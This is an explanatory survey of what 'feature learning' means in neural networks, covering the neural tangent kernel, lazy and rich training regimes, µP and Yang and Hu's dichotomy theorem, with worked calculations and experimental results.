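# What counts as feature learning in neural networks, and how to measure it

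## Features, kernels and the two ways a wide network can train

Feature learning is the process by which a neural network builds its own description of the data during training, instead of relying on one an engineer supplied. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that each turn one vector into another. Gradient descent trains the network by changing the parameters in small steps that reduce its error on a set of examples. A network that classifies photographs starts from pixels, and the usual explanation for its success is that its intermediate layers come to respond to more useful features, such as edges, textures or parts of objects.

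This is widely accepted as a loose description, but not as a definition. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the definition of feature learning "much debated" and find agreement on only one minimum requirement, which is that training must change the values the hidden layers produce for a given input.

A network can fit its training data while its hidden values barely change. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps and compared the weights before and after. The relative change in the weights was smaller in wider networks. It fell as one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and as one over the width in the layers between. In the limit of infinite width,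 the hidden values stay the same during training, but the output still reaches the correct answers. Much of the disagreement about feature learning begins with whether such a network has learned any features.

### A two-layer network and its feature kernel

Take the network

f(x) = V·φ(Ux),

which Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, also use as their introductory case. The input x is a vector, for example the pixels of an image. U is a matrix with n rows, and φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. V is a row of n numbers that combines the results into one output. The number n is the width.

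The vector h(x) = φ(Ux) contains the *hidden activations* for the input x. The *feature map* is the function that takes x to h(x). In a deeper network, it maps the input to the activations of a chosen layer, usually the last hidden one, which has only a linear step after it. Each entry of h is a feature in this sense, whether or not a person can interpret it.

The *feature kernel* compares two inputs through their activations:

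F(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′) / n.

For a set of 100 images, the kernel F is a 100 by 100 table of numbers, in which a large entry means that the layer responds to two images in a similar way. Some changes to the activations do not affect F. For example, if training only rotated all activation vectors together, F would stay the same, and a new last layer could fully undo the rotation. Yang and Hu apply this to a common form of transfer learning, in which engineers discard the last layer of a trained network, keep the features and fit a new linear layer to another task. The result depends on the features only through their kernel, so the original training contributed nothing if it left F unchanged.

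### Fitting with features that stay fixed

A kernel method is a way of fitting data in which the features never change. The predictor is a weighted sum

g(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + … + w_pψ_p(x),

where someone has chosen the functions ψ in advance and training adjusts only the weights w. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give an example with polynomials: to fit noisy samples of a smooth curve, take the first p Legendre polynomials (a standard family of increasing degree) as features and solve for the weights. When there are more polynomials than samples, many choices of weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero picks the one with the smallest weights. It therefore prefers features that are large on the data, which here are the polynomials of low degree. The preference comes from how the features were scaled beforehand.

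The same predictor can also be written using a kernel. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors to the weights. If the predictor starts at zero, it is therefore a sum over those examples, g(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = Σₖ ψₖ(x)ψₖ(x′) is the kernel. The prediction for a new input is based on the training inputs it resembles. K measures this resemblance and is fixed before any labels are used.

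Training only V in a neural network, with U frozen at random values, is exactly a kernel method. The features are random functions of the input, and the kernel is the feature kernel F up to a constant.

### The neural tangent kernel

If U trains as well, the network is no longer linear in its parameters, but close to its starting point it nearly is. Write θ for all the entries of U and V together and θ₀ for their initial values. The first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters is

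f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side can still be a complicated function of x. In θ it is a straight line, and apart from the constant starting function it is a kernel method, with one fixed feature for every parameter: the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter at the start of training. Its kernel is

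K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this object, known by its initials as the NTK.

The NTK governs how the output moves. Suppose the loss is half the squared error on training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the steps are very small, with learning rate η. The parameters then move at the rate −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). The output at any input x moves at the rate given by the inner product of that motion with ∇f(x), so

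df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact for any network, even a nonlinear one, if K is computed from the current parameters. Holding K at its initial value makes it an approximation. Lee and colleagues solve the equation in closed form when this approximation is valid. The vector of training errors at time t is then its initial value multiplied by the matrix exponential e^(−ηKt), and the errors shrink to zero if no eigenvalue of K on the training inputs is zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their weight scaling, the NTK of an infinitely wide network is non-random at initialization and stays constant during training.

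For the two-layer network the kernel is short enough to write out. Let each entry of V be vᵢ/√n, let uᵢ be the rows of U, and draw all the vᵢ and the entries of uᵢ from a standard normal distribution. Then

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)φ(uᵢ·x′) + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢ·x)φ′(uᵢ·x′)(x·x′).

The first sum comes from the derivatives with respect to the last layer and is the feature kernel F. The second comes from the derivatives with respect to the first layer. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses the same split for a two-layer linear network. The feature kernel is therefore only one part of the NTK, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other. The word "feature" also has two meanings here. The linearized model's features are gradients, one per parameter, while the feature map's features are activations, one per hidden unit.

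Small shifts in many hidden activations can add up to a much larger change in the output. Suppose the width n is 10,000, the inputs have length one, and a gradient step is large enough to move the output by about 1. The gradient for uᵢ contains the factor vᵢ/√n, so each hidden activation, of typical size 1, shifts by about 0.01. The last layer multiplies each shift by a weight of about 0.01 and adds up the 10,000 products. Because the shift of unit i is proportional to vᵢ, the products all have the same sign, and the total is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the signs were random, most of the sum would cancel, leaving about 0.01. Lee and colleagues describe the activations as moving by vanishing amounts that "collectively conspire" to change the output.

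In the feature kernel F, by contrast, the shifts are multiplied by the activations of another input, whose signs are unrelated to vᵢ, so the terms largely cancel. This agrees with the measurements by Lee and colleagues, in which the kernel changes fell roughly as one over the width, faster than the upper bound of one over its square root. The neglected part of the Taylor expansion is also small. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, estimates that in a three-layer linear network the second-order term is about the squared length of the change in the activation vector, divided by the width. With the numbers above, that would be one part in ten thousand.

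### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour *lazy training* in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Training is lazy if the network and its linearization, started from the same parameters, stay close until training stops. The two are always close early in training, but surprisingly they can stay close throughout. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, contrast this "kernel" regime with a *rich* regime, in which gradient descent favours solutions that no fixed kernel would produce. The linear approximation fails in the rich regime because the network's internal representation changes.

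Papers define lazy training in slightly different ways. *From Lazy to Rich* calls training lazy when the NTK is constant, whereas *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) calls it lazy when the hidden representations change by a vanishingly small amount. The two definitions mostly agree for very wide networks trained in the usual way, which is probably why researchers switch between them so freely.

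The regime a network trains in depends on more than its width. The simplest control is the *output scale*, a constant α that multiplies the network's output f. Suppose the scaled output αf starts at zero and has to move by 1. Then f has to move by only 1/α, and the parameters by an amount proportional to 1/α. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion contributes α × 1/α = 1, and the second-order term contributes α × 1/α² = 1/α. A large output scale therefore makes training lazy, while a small one makes the parameters move far enough for the second-order term to matter. Chizat and colleagues proved a version of this for essentially any smooth model with parameters, including models that aren't neural networks. They therefore attribute lazy training more to the choice of scale, which is often implicit, than to the number of parameters.

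Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference. A network of width 200 is trained to match a small teacher network with three ReLU units on two-dimensional inputs. The hidden units' weight vectors grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions when the output multiplier is 0.1, but hardly move when it is 30, although the loss still falls.

The symbol's meaning varies between papers. Karkada divides the output by a constant γ, so a large γ means rich training. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* likewise uses a tiny γ, 0.00001, to approximate the lazy limit. A reader who applies this convention to a paper that uses the opposite one will get the result backwards.

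The output scale is a number set for one network, while a *parametrization* is a rule for how such numbers (initial weights, multipliers, learning rates) depend on the width. The NTK parametrization puts a factor of 1/√n in front of the last layer and uses a learning rate that does not depend on width. Replacing that factor with 1/n and multiplying the learning rate by n gives what Yang and Hu call the mean-field parametrization. At width 10,000, this lowers the initial output from about 1 to about 0.01, and one gradient step then shifts each activation by an amount comparable to its own size instead of by a hundredth of it. Yang and Hu base their formal criterion for feature learning on this difference as the width goes to infinity. Karkada shows that the output scale and the parametrization are essentially the same control. Dividing the output of an NTK-parametrized network by √n, with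 the learning rate adjusted to match, turns the lazy limit into the rich one, and dividing by smaller powers of n gives the cases in between.

### Two older senses of the phrase

The term "feature learning" predates the distinction between the two ways a wide network can train. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) use it to mean learning representations that make it easier to extract useful information when building a classifier or another predictor. They contrast this with designing features by hand and with kernel machines, which need a suitable measure of similarity in advance. They also note that learning a representation and putting a kernel machine on top amounts to learning the kernel. Feature learning in this sense is judged by how useful the features are, regardless of how much they changed during training.

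The literature on lazy and rich training, from 2018 on, uses "feature learning" to describe a kind of training dynamics. A network learns features if training changes its internal representation in a way that no linear model could reproduce, whether or not the result is useful.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, separate the two senses and show that a network with richer dynamics can learn a less useful representation. They trained a four-layer network on images of digits in which the first ten pixels encoded the correct label. In the test images, those pixels encoded a random label. The fully trained network was rich by their measure, but it came to rely on the ten pixels and did badly on the test. A network in which only the last layer was trained, which is lazy by construction, used the whole image and did better. The example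 is contrived, and Nam and colleagues say that rich dynamics and useful representations often occur together, but it shows that the two senses can't share one definition. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) raises a different objection, that a division into two regimes is too coarse to describe how representations change in training.

Researchers now work with at least five views of what feature learning requires:

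- Hidden activations must change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows.
- The network must depart from its linear approximation around the initial parameters.
- The internal kernels must adapt to the data, so that inputs become similar or dissimilar in ways that reflect what the network is learning.
- The features must capture the structure of the task, such as the few directions of a high-dimensional input on which the answer depends.
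- Features are directions in the space of activations that carry a meaning, and learning them means acquiring such directions.

These views differ on whether a criterion stated for infinitely wide networks describes the finite ones that people train. They also differ on whether more change in a representation means better features, and on how to measure that change, since a measure such as the distance from the initial kernel can register change of any kind, useful or not.

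## The view that hidden activations must change at large width

Training changes the hidden activations of any finite network at least slightly, so a requirement that they change needs a threshold. Yang and Hu base theirs on how the size of the change depends on the network's width. They count a change as feature learning if it stays roughly the same size, rather than shrinking towards zero, as the width grows from a thousand to a million.

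### The criterion

The criterion applies to a parametrization, because a single network has only one width and therefore no limit. Write h_t(x) for the last hidden activations on input x after t steps of gradient descent, and Δh_t(x) for their change since initialization. Yang and Hu measure the size of the change per coordinate, which is

‖Δh_t(x)‖ / √n,

the root-mean-square change of a single activation. A parametrization *admits feature learning* if this number stays above some positive constant as n goes to infinity, for at least one input, one step t ≥ 1 and one training routine. A training routine is a learning rate, a sequence of training examples and a loss function. A companion definition uses the feature kernel F. A parametrization *evolves the feature kernel* if the change in F(x, x′) stays away from zero in the same sense for some pair of inputs.

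Neither definition depends on test error or on what any feature represents. Both also average over all units, so a change confined to a few units does not count. If one unit in a layer of 10,000 changed by 1 and the others did not change, the root-mean-square change would be √(1/10,000) = 0.01, and it would keep falling as the width grew. The change would not count even if it had made that unit a perfect detector for a class.

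### One gradient step at width 10,000

Yang and Hu motivate the criterion with a calculation short enough to follow by hand. Take a two-layer network whose input x is a single number,

f(x) = m Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢx),

where all the vᵢ and uᵢ start as standard normal draws. In the NTK parametrization the multiplier m is 1/√n and the learning rate λ is 1. In the mean-field parametrization m is 1/n and λ is n. The network takes one step on a single example (x₀, y₀). Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and suppose that χ, x₀ and x are all about 1.

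The derivative of f(x₀) with respect to uᵢ is m vᵢφ′(uᵢx₀)x₀, so the step moves uᵢ by −λχ times that amount. The activation hᵢ(x) = φ(uᵢx) then moves by about

Δhᵢ(x) ≈ −λm · χx₀x φ′(uᵢx₀)φ′(uᵢx)vᵢ.

Everything after λm has a typical size of 1 at any width, so λm alone determines the order of magnitude. In the NTK parametrization, λm equals 1/√n, which is 0.01 at width 10,000 and 0.001 at width one million. In the mean-field parametrization, it equals n × 1/n = 1 at every width. The NTK parametrization therefore fails the criterion, at least for this step, and the mean-field parametrization meets it.

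The output changes by about 1 in both cases. This change is the sum of three contributions, each a sum of 10,000 products. The last-layer weight that acts on unit i is mvᵢ, with a typical size of 0.01 in the NTK parametrization and 0.0001 in the mean-field one. One step changes this weight by about λm², which is 0.0001 in both.

| Contribution to the change in the output | NTK | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
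| Old last-layer weights × change in activations | 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1 |
| Change in last-layer weights × old activations | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1 | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1 |
| Change in last-layer weights × change in activations | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1 |

The products in the first row add up instead of cancelling because each shift is proportional to the weight vᵢ that multiplies it, as in the earlier example.

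The contribution in the third row distinguishes the two kinds of training. It is the product of two changes, each proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate quadruples it. A method with a fixed kernel cannot produce such a term, because its output changes in exact proportion to the learning rate. In the NTK parametrization, the third contribution disappears as the width grows, and the other two become proportional to the learning rate. In the mean-field parametrization, the third contribution stays as large as the other two.

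The feature kernel follows the activations. Its change is

[Δh(x)·h(x′) + h(x)·Δh(x′) + Δh(x)·Δh(x′)] / n,

where h is the vector before the step. In the NTK parametrization each of these averages is at most about 0.01 at width 10,000 and vanishes in the limit. In the mean-field parametrization they generally do not vanish.

### A family of parametrizations and the exponent r

The NTK and mean-field rules are two points in a larger family, which Yang and Hu call *abc-parametrizations*. Consider a network with L hidden layers of width n, and therefore L + 1 weight matrices. Three kinds of number specify how it depends on the width:

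- The network uses the weights W_l = n^(−a_l) w_l in layer l, where w_l holds the parameters that training adjusts.
- The entries of w_l start as random normal draws with standard deviation n^(−b_l).
- The learning rate is ηn^(−c), where η does not depend on width.

Different values of a_l, b_l and c can describe the same network. Adding θ to every a_l, subtracting θ from every b_l and subtracting 2θ from c leaves the output unchanged at every step of training. The mean-field rule can therefore be written with a learning rate proportional to n or with a constant learning rate, although the two forms look unrelated.

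Yang and Hu discard two kinds of rule before classifying the rest. A rule is *unstable* if activations or outputs grow without bound as the width increases, and *trivial* if the output stops changing altogether. For the rules that survive, one exponent r describes the movement of the last hidden activations, which change by about n^(−r) per coordinate:

r = min(a_(L+1) + b_(L+1), 2a_(L+1) + c) + c − 1 + min over hidden layers l of (2a_l + 1 if l = 1, otherwise 2a_l).

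The first minimum comes from the error signal that reaches a hidden layer, which is about as large as the last layer's weights. These weights have an initial part of size n^(−(a+b)) and a learned part of size n^(−(2a+c)), with a, b and c taken at the last layer, and the larger part dominates. The learning rate contributes c. The layer's own multiplier enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the network uses the updated weight, which gives 2a_l. The −1 comes from the next forward pass, where the update multiplies activations similar to those that produced it, so n products add up without cancelling. The first layer's input has a fixed number of entries, so this growth with n does not occur there, and the extra 1 cancels the −1. The last minimum selects the hidden layer whose update has the largest effect.

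For the NTK parametrization, the first minimum is min(1/2, 1) = 1/2, c is 0, and every hidden layer gives 1 in the last term. So r = 1/2 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 1/2, which agrees with the one-step calculation. The table gives the values for the four rules that Yang and Hu compare.

| | Standard, learning rate 1/n | NTK | Mean-field, one hidden layer | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 in the first layer, then 1/2 | 0, then 1 | −1/2 in the first layer, 0 in the middle, 1/2 in the last |
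| b | 0 in the first layer, then 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Admits feature learning | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Rules also exist for every value of r between 0 and 1/2. With r = 1/4, the activations move by about 0.1 at width 10,000 and by 0.01 at width 100 million. The criterion puts this rule in the same class as the NTK parametrization, although at width 10,000 its activations move ten times as far. The division is sharp only in the limit, and at any width people can build, the change in the activations is a matter of degree.

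### The maximal update parametrization

The first column of the table describes the standard parametrization, which is the default initialization in PyTorch. It is unstable with a constant learning rate. In Yang and Hu's example with two hidden layers, one step with a learning rate of n^(−c) changes the output by about n^(1−c), so the learning rate can be no larger than about 1/n. At that rate, the last hidden activations move by only 1/√n.

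At width n, a learning rate of 1/√n would change the hidden activations by order 1, but it would also make the output jump by about √n, or 100 at width 10,000. Microsoft Research's plain-language article *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* attributes this jump to correlation between the weights and the activations they multiply. At initialization the two are independent, so most of the sum of their products cancels. A gradient step correlates them, which makes the sum larger by a factor of √n.

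Yang and Hu modify the standard parametrization in two steps. First, they divide the output by √n, which lets the learning rate stay constant and the last hidden activations move by order 1. The first hidden layer's activations still move by only about 1/n per coordinate. Second, they multiply the first layer's weights by √n and shrink their initial values by the same factor, which leaves the initial network unchanged but makes the first layer's updates n times larger. The result is the *maximal update parametrization*, or µP, with exponent r = min(1, 1) + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.

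µP is maximal in a precise sense. The update to each hidden weight matrix changes that layer's result by order 1, and both the initial and the learned part of the last layer contribute to the output. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable abc-parametrization for which all of this holds, apart from the rewritings described above. With one hidden layer it coincides with the mean-field rule. They also checked the predicted learning rates on networks with two hidden layers, trained to classify the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The largest workable learning rate fell as one over the width in the standard parametrization and stayed constant in µP.

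The definition requires activations to change only in the last hidden layer. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) requires them to change in every hidden layer, and requires both the activations and their change after a gradient step to have order 1 per coordinate. A restatement in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the requirements that the features be finite at initialization and that both the predictions and the features evolve in finite time.

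Yang and colleagues also explain why looking at the weights can mislead. In a middle layer of width 10,000 under µP, a typical initial weight is about 1/√n = 0.01 and a typical update is about 1/n = 0.0001, a change of one percent per entry. But the initial matrix is random and spreads its effect over thousands of directions, while the update acts almost entirely along the direction of the incoming activations. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, is therefore a better basis for comparison. By that measure the update is as large as the initial matrix, so whether the popular claim that weights hardly move in wide networks is true depends on the norm.

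Yang and colleagues trained networks of several widths on the same task. As width increased, the relative change in the activations stayed level under µP and fell under the NTK parametrization.

### Either features or a kernel

Yang and Hu's first main theorem shows that a stable and nontrivial abc-parametrization admits feature learning if and only if it evolves the feature kernel, and that both happen exactly when r = 0. A rotation of all the activation vectors could satisfy the definition of feature learning without changing the kernel, but the theorem implies that any parametrization in this family that changes the activations also changes the kernel.

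The second theorem is about the output. A parametrization is in the *kernel regime* if there is a fixed kernel K such that, in the limit, every step of every training routine changes the output by

f_(t+1)(x) − f_t(x) = −ηK(x, x_t)χ_t,

where x_t is the training input at step t and χ_t is the loss derivative there. This happens exactly when r > 0. Since stability requires r ≥ 0, every rule either admits feature learning or is in the kernel regime, and never both. Yang and Hu call this the *Dynamical Dichotomy*. It is more than a matter of definition, because one side refers to the activations inside the network and the other only to how the output moves.

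Yang and Hu prove that r = 0 excludes a kernel by analyzing a single gradient step. They show that, with a small enough learning rate, the step moves the activations by order 1 per coordinate and changes the output by an amount that is not proportional to χ. A bounded activation function such as tanh gives the intuition. If the input to tanh moves by an amount that does not shrink with width, raising the learning rate eventually pushes it into the flat part of the curve, where the output can no longer respond in proportion. In the kernel regime, the input moves by a vanishing amount, and tanh is effectively linear over that range.

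The dichotomy also rules out intermediate limits, so no stable abc-parametrization yields a corrected NTK, with a second-order term added to the kernel equation. In the feature-learning regime, the output at initialization must tend to zero, and the trained function no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights, so two infinitely wide µP networks that see the same data in the same order learn the same function.

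### What the theorems assume

The results assume that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. Yang and Hu defend this assumption by citing evidence that, on a fixed computing budget, training a larger model for a shorter time works better. Still, the theorem does not cover a wide network that leaves the kernel regime only after a number of steps that grows with its width. The results also assume a fixed input dimension and plain layered networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, although *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers.

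The dichotomy also depends on the activation function. Yang and Hu prove it for tanh and for a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and expect it to hold more generally. It fails for a linear network with one hidden layer when only the first layer is trained. The output V·Ux is linear in the trained weights U, so gradient descent is exactly a kernel method. But with mean-field scaling, the activations Ux still change by order 1, so the network admits feature learning while in the kernel regime.

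The example is artificial, but it matters for the wider disagreement because it shows that moving the activations and departing from a linear model are separate properties. They coincide only when something else, usually a nonlinearity or the training of a second layer, links them. People who define feature learning by the first property will disagree about this network with those who define it by the second, and they can't use the theorem to decide who is right.

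Yang and Hu's definition also counts a trivial case as feature learning. If the last layer's initial weights and updates are both too small, the hidden activations can change by order 1 while the output stays at its initial value. Yang and Hu remark that such learning would be useless, and they exclude it with a separate condition that the output must change.

*Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) sorts two-layer networks into three classes, rather than Yang and Hu's two. The classes depend on whether the change in input weights, relative to their initial size, goes to zero, stays finite or goes to infinity as the width grows. In the third class, which the paper calls condensed, the active units gather around a few directions. Yang and Hu's classification mostly excludes a separate regime like this, because it requires activations of order 1 at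 the start, and an infinite relative change needs initial weights that are tiny compared with what training adds.

### A "rather weak" notion

Yang and Hu describe their own definition as "rather weak". It is met if the activations change under even one training routine, and it doesn't cover the quality of the features, such as whether they help with a later task. They respond to the first limitation by pointing out that their proofs show the activations changing in much more general scenarios than the definition requires. They rely on experiments to address the second.

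The weakness can also be a merit. Yang and colleagues suggest "nontrivial feature evolution" as another name for what they measure, and accept that other researchers may prefer a definition based on interpretable units. They argue that any other reasonable definition would also require this evolution. This is plausible if a feature is something a hidden layer computes, because a layer that still computes what it did at random initialization has learned nothing. The argument is weaker if features can exist elsewhere. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that the last hidden layer stays random and fixed in the NTK limit, but still proposes a way to recover features from a lazy network.

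The criterion is much weaker as a sufficient condition, and later work on µP shows that it leaves out how diverse the activations remain. In *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 under four parametrizations. They measured how far the activations moved and how diverse they remained, using the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between different images' activations. An eigenvalue near zero means that some image's activation vector is nearly a linear combination of the others.

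In the standard and NTK parametrizations, the activations stayed diverse but hardly changed at large width. In a deep version of the mean-field rule, which divides by n in every layer after the first, they changed but lost their diversity as the width grew. Only µP activations both changed and stayed diverse. Networks that lose diversity can still meet the criterion that hidden activations change. For example, *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes a case in which this deep mean-field rule is trivial at initialization but learns features in every layer after the first gradient step.

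Chen and colleagues also prove that µP preserves diversity in the infinite-width limit for a class of smooth activation functions that includes the sigmoid, tanh and SiLU. The activations move substantially and stay linearly independent, and if training converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. This diversity does not follow from the requirement that activations move.

### Why a frozen kernel makes pretraining useless

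Yang and Hu thought even a weak notion of feature learning was worth having. They argued that feature learning matters in practice because of pretraining, in which engineers train a model, such as the language model BERT, on one large task and then adapt it to others. If pretraining leaves the feature kernel unchanged, it cannot help a new linear layer on top of the old features, as explained earlier.

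They also prove a stronger result. Suppose engineers pretrain a network in the kernel regime, replace its last layer with a new layer or even a whole new network, and then train everything, including the old layers, on the second task. In the infinite-width limit, the final function is the same as it would be without pretraining.

The single gradient step shows why pretraining is futile outside the feature-learning regime. The small shifts from pretraining move the output only because their signs match those of the old last-layer weights. A new last layer has random weights, so the shifts' contributions to the output mostly cancel. What the network learned was stored in the match between the hidden layer and the old last layer, so it is lost when that layer is discarded. According to *Tensor Programs IVb*, the same is true with adaptive optimizers.

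This is the strongest argument for the criterion, because it ties an abstract condition on limits to everyday engineering practice. But as Yang and Hu point out, the theorem does not cover methods that keep the last layer after pretraining and only adjust it. With those methods, pretraining might still help in the kernel regime, and only an experiment can show by how much.

### Word2Vec and Omniglot

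Yang and Hu ran two such comparisons in 2020, one of each kind. Both use networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, because for most nonlinear networks the computation needed to find the exact µP limit grows exponentially with training time. The infinitely wide linear network is easy to simulate because its weights remain combinations of the initial random vectors, so only the coefficients need to be tracked. It behaves exactly like a finite network with as many hidden units as inputs and outputs combined, started from a diagonal matrix instead of random weights.

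The first task was Word2Vec, an early method of pretraining on text. The network learns to recognize which word belongs in a given context, and its hidden activations for a word serve as that word's vector. Yang and Hu tested the vectors on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The model computes the vector for "man" minus "woman" plus "queen" and picks the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. They trained on two extracts from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, text8 (71,291 distinct words) and the larger fil9 (142,276).

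| Text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | µP limit | NTK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The zeros are expected in theory because word vectors in the NTK limit keep their initial random inner products. The model therefore picks a word at random and is right about once in 71,000 attempts on text8. The finite networks in the comparison use µP, and their accuracy rises toward that of the µP limit as width grows. In a plot of the vectors for American cities and states, the two groups separate in the µP limit but mix randomly in the NTK limit.

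The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model is given one example each of five characters and must then sort new examples into the five classes, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Yang and Hu pretrained with MAML, which trains the initial weights so that a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. MAML keeps the last layer, so the theorem on transfer does not apply and the kernel limits could have done well. The µP limit reached 66.42%, compared with 47.82% for the NTK limit of a ReLU network and 41.68% for that of a linear network.

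A µP network with two hidden units scored 55.34%, well above the infinitely wide ReLU network in the kernel regime. Feature learning helped more here than a nonlinearity. The score barely rose beyond a few dozen units, from 66.21% at width 32 to 66.43% at width 512. Yang and Hu write that the infinite µP network outperforms the finite ones on both tasks, but on Omniglot the difference between it and networks of width 128 or more is smaller than the variation between runs.

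The two experiments give the criterion limited support. Networks trained under rules that move the activations learned something useful, while those trained under the other rules did badly or failed completely. But Yang and Hu chose both tasks because they depend on learned features, and the networks were linear, so the dichotomy theorem's assumptions don't cover them. The results show that the kernel limit can be a poor model of what networks do in pretraining. They don't show that a network whose activations move has learned good features, because every µP network was trained on a task where moving the activations helped.

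## The view that a network must depart from its linear approximation

Unlike the activation criterion, a comparison between a network and its linearization can classify a single network. A researcher can train both from the same starting parameters, at any width, and see whether they diverge. On this view, a network that stays close to its linearization has learned no features, because it has only reweighted the fixed functions ∇f(x; θ₀) set by its random initialization. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes such a network as effectively a fixed feature extractor. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges but still not explain feature learning.

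Researchers often express the same view through the NTK. In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) place a model in the kernel regime if its NTK stays unchanged throughout training and the dynamics are linear in the parameters, and in the feature-learning regime otherwise. The two conditions go together because the NTK determines how the output changes, so a network whose NTK never changes follows its linearization.

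The kernel has to be computed over only the parameters that training adjusts. If training adjusts only the last layer, the network is exactly linear in the trained parameters. But an NTK computed over all parameters would still change, because the derivatives with respect to the frozen first layer contain the last layer's weights.

Laziness is also a property of a whole training run. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (Tu, Aranguri and Jacot, 2024) lists what a lazy run requires: many more neurons than data points, large initial weights, a small learning rate, and early stopping if the loss is cross-entropy or training includes weight decay. A network can be lazy for its first thousand steps and leave the lazy regime later.

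### When the output moves faster than its derivative

Chizat and colleagues derive a condition for laziness by comparing two effects of one small gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction, and it changes the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters by some other fraction. Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second, because the network then fits the data before its derivative has noticeably changed. For the squared error this holds when

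κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f₀ is the initial output, y the target, and Df₀ and D²f₀ the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can be lazy even when κ is large.

A network with only two weights is enough to see both outcomes. Let f(x) = vux, with x = 1 and a target of 1, and start with u = c and v = 0. The first derivative has squared length c² and the second derivative has norm 1, so κ = 1/c². The NTK is u² + v². Gradient descent in very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, and it follows that

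K = √(c⁴ + 4f²).

| Initial weight c | κ | NTK at the start | NTK at the end | Hidden weight u at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.02 | 10.0005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks fit the target and all have width 1. Only the first is lazy.

The condition also explains why a large output scale α makes training lazy. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio ‖D²f₀‖/‖Df₀‖² falls as 1/α. For κ to fall too, the scaled initial output αf₀ must stay bounded. Otherwise, the distance to the target grows with α and cancels this decrease. Chizat and colleagues therefore set the initial output to zero, either by subtracting the initial function or by building the network from two identical halves whose outputs have opposite signs.

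They prove that if the network's initial output is zero, its parameters stay within order 1/α² of the linearization's over a fixed training time, and its outputs stay within order 1/α. If the model also has enough parameters to fit any set of outputs and the loss is strongly convex, the outputs stay close to the linearization's throughout training, and training converges to a global minimum. With too few parameters, a lazy model can settle in a local minimum, although better parameters may exist further away.

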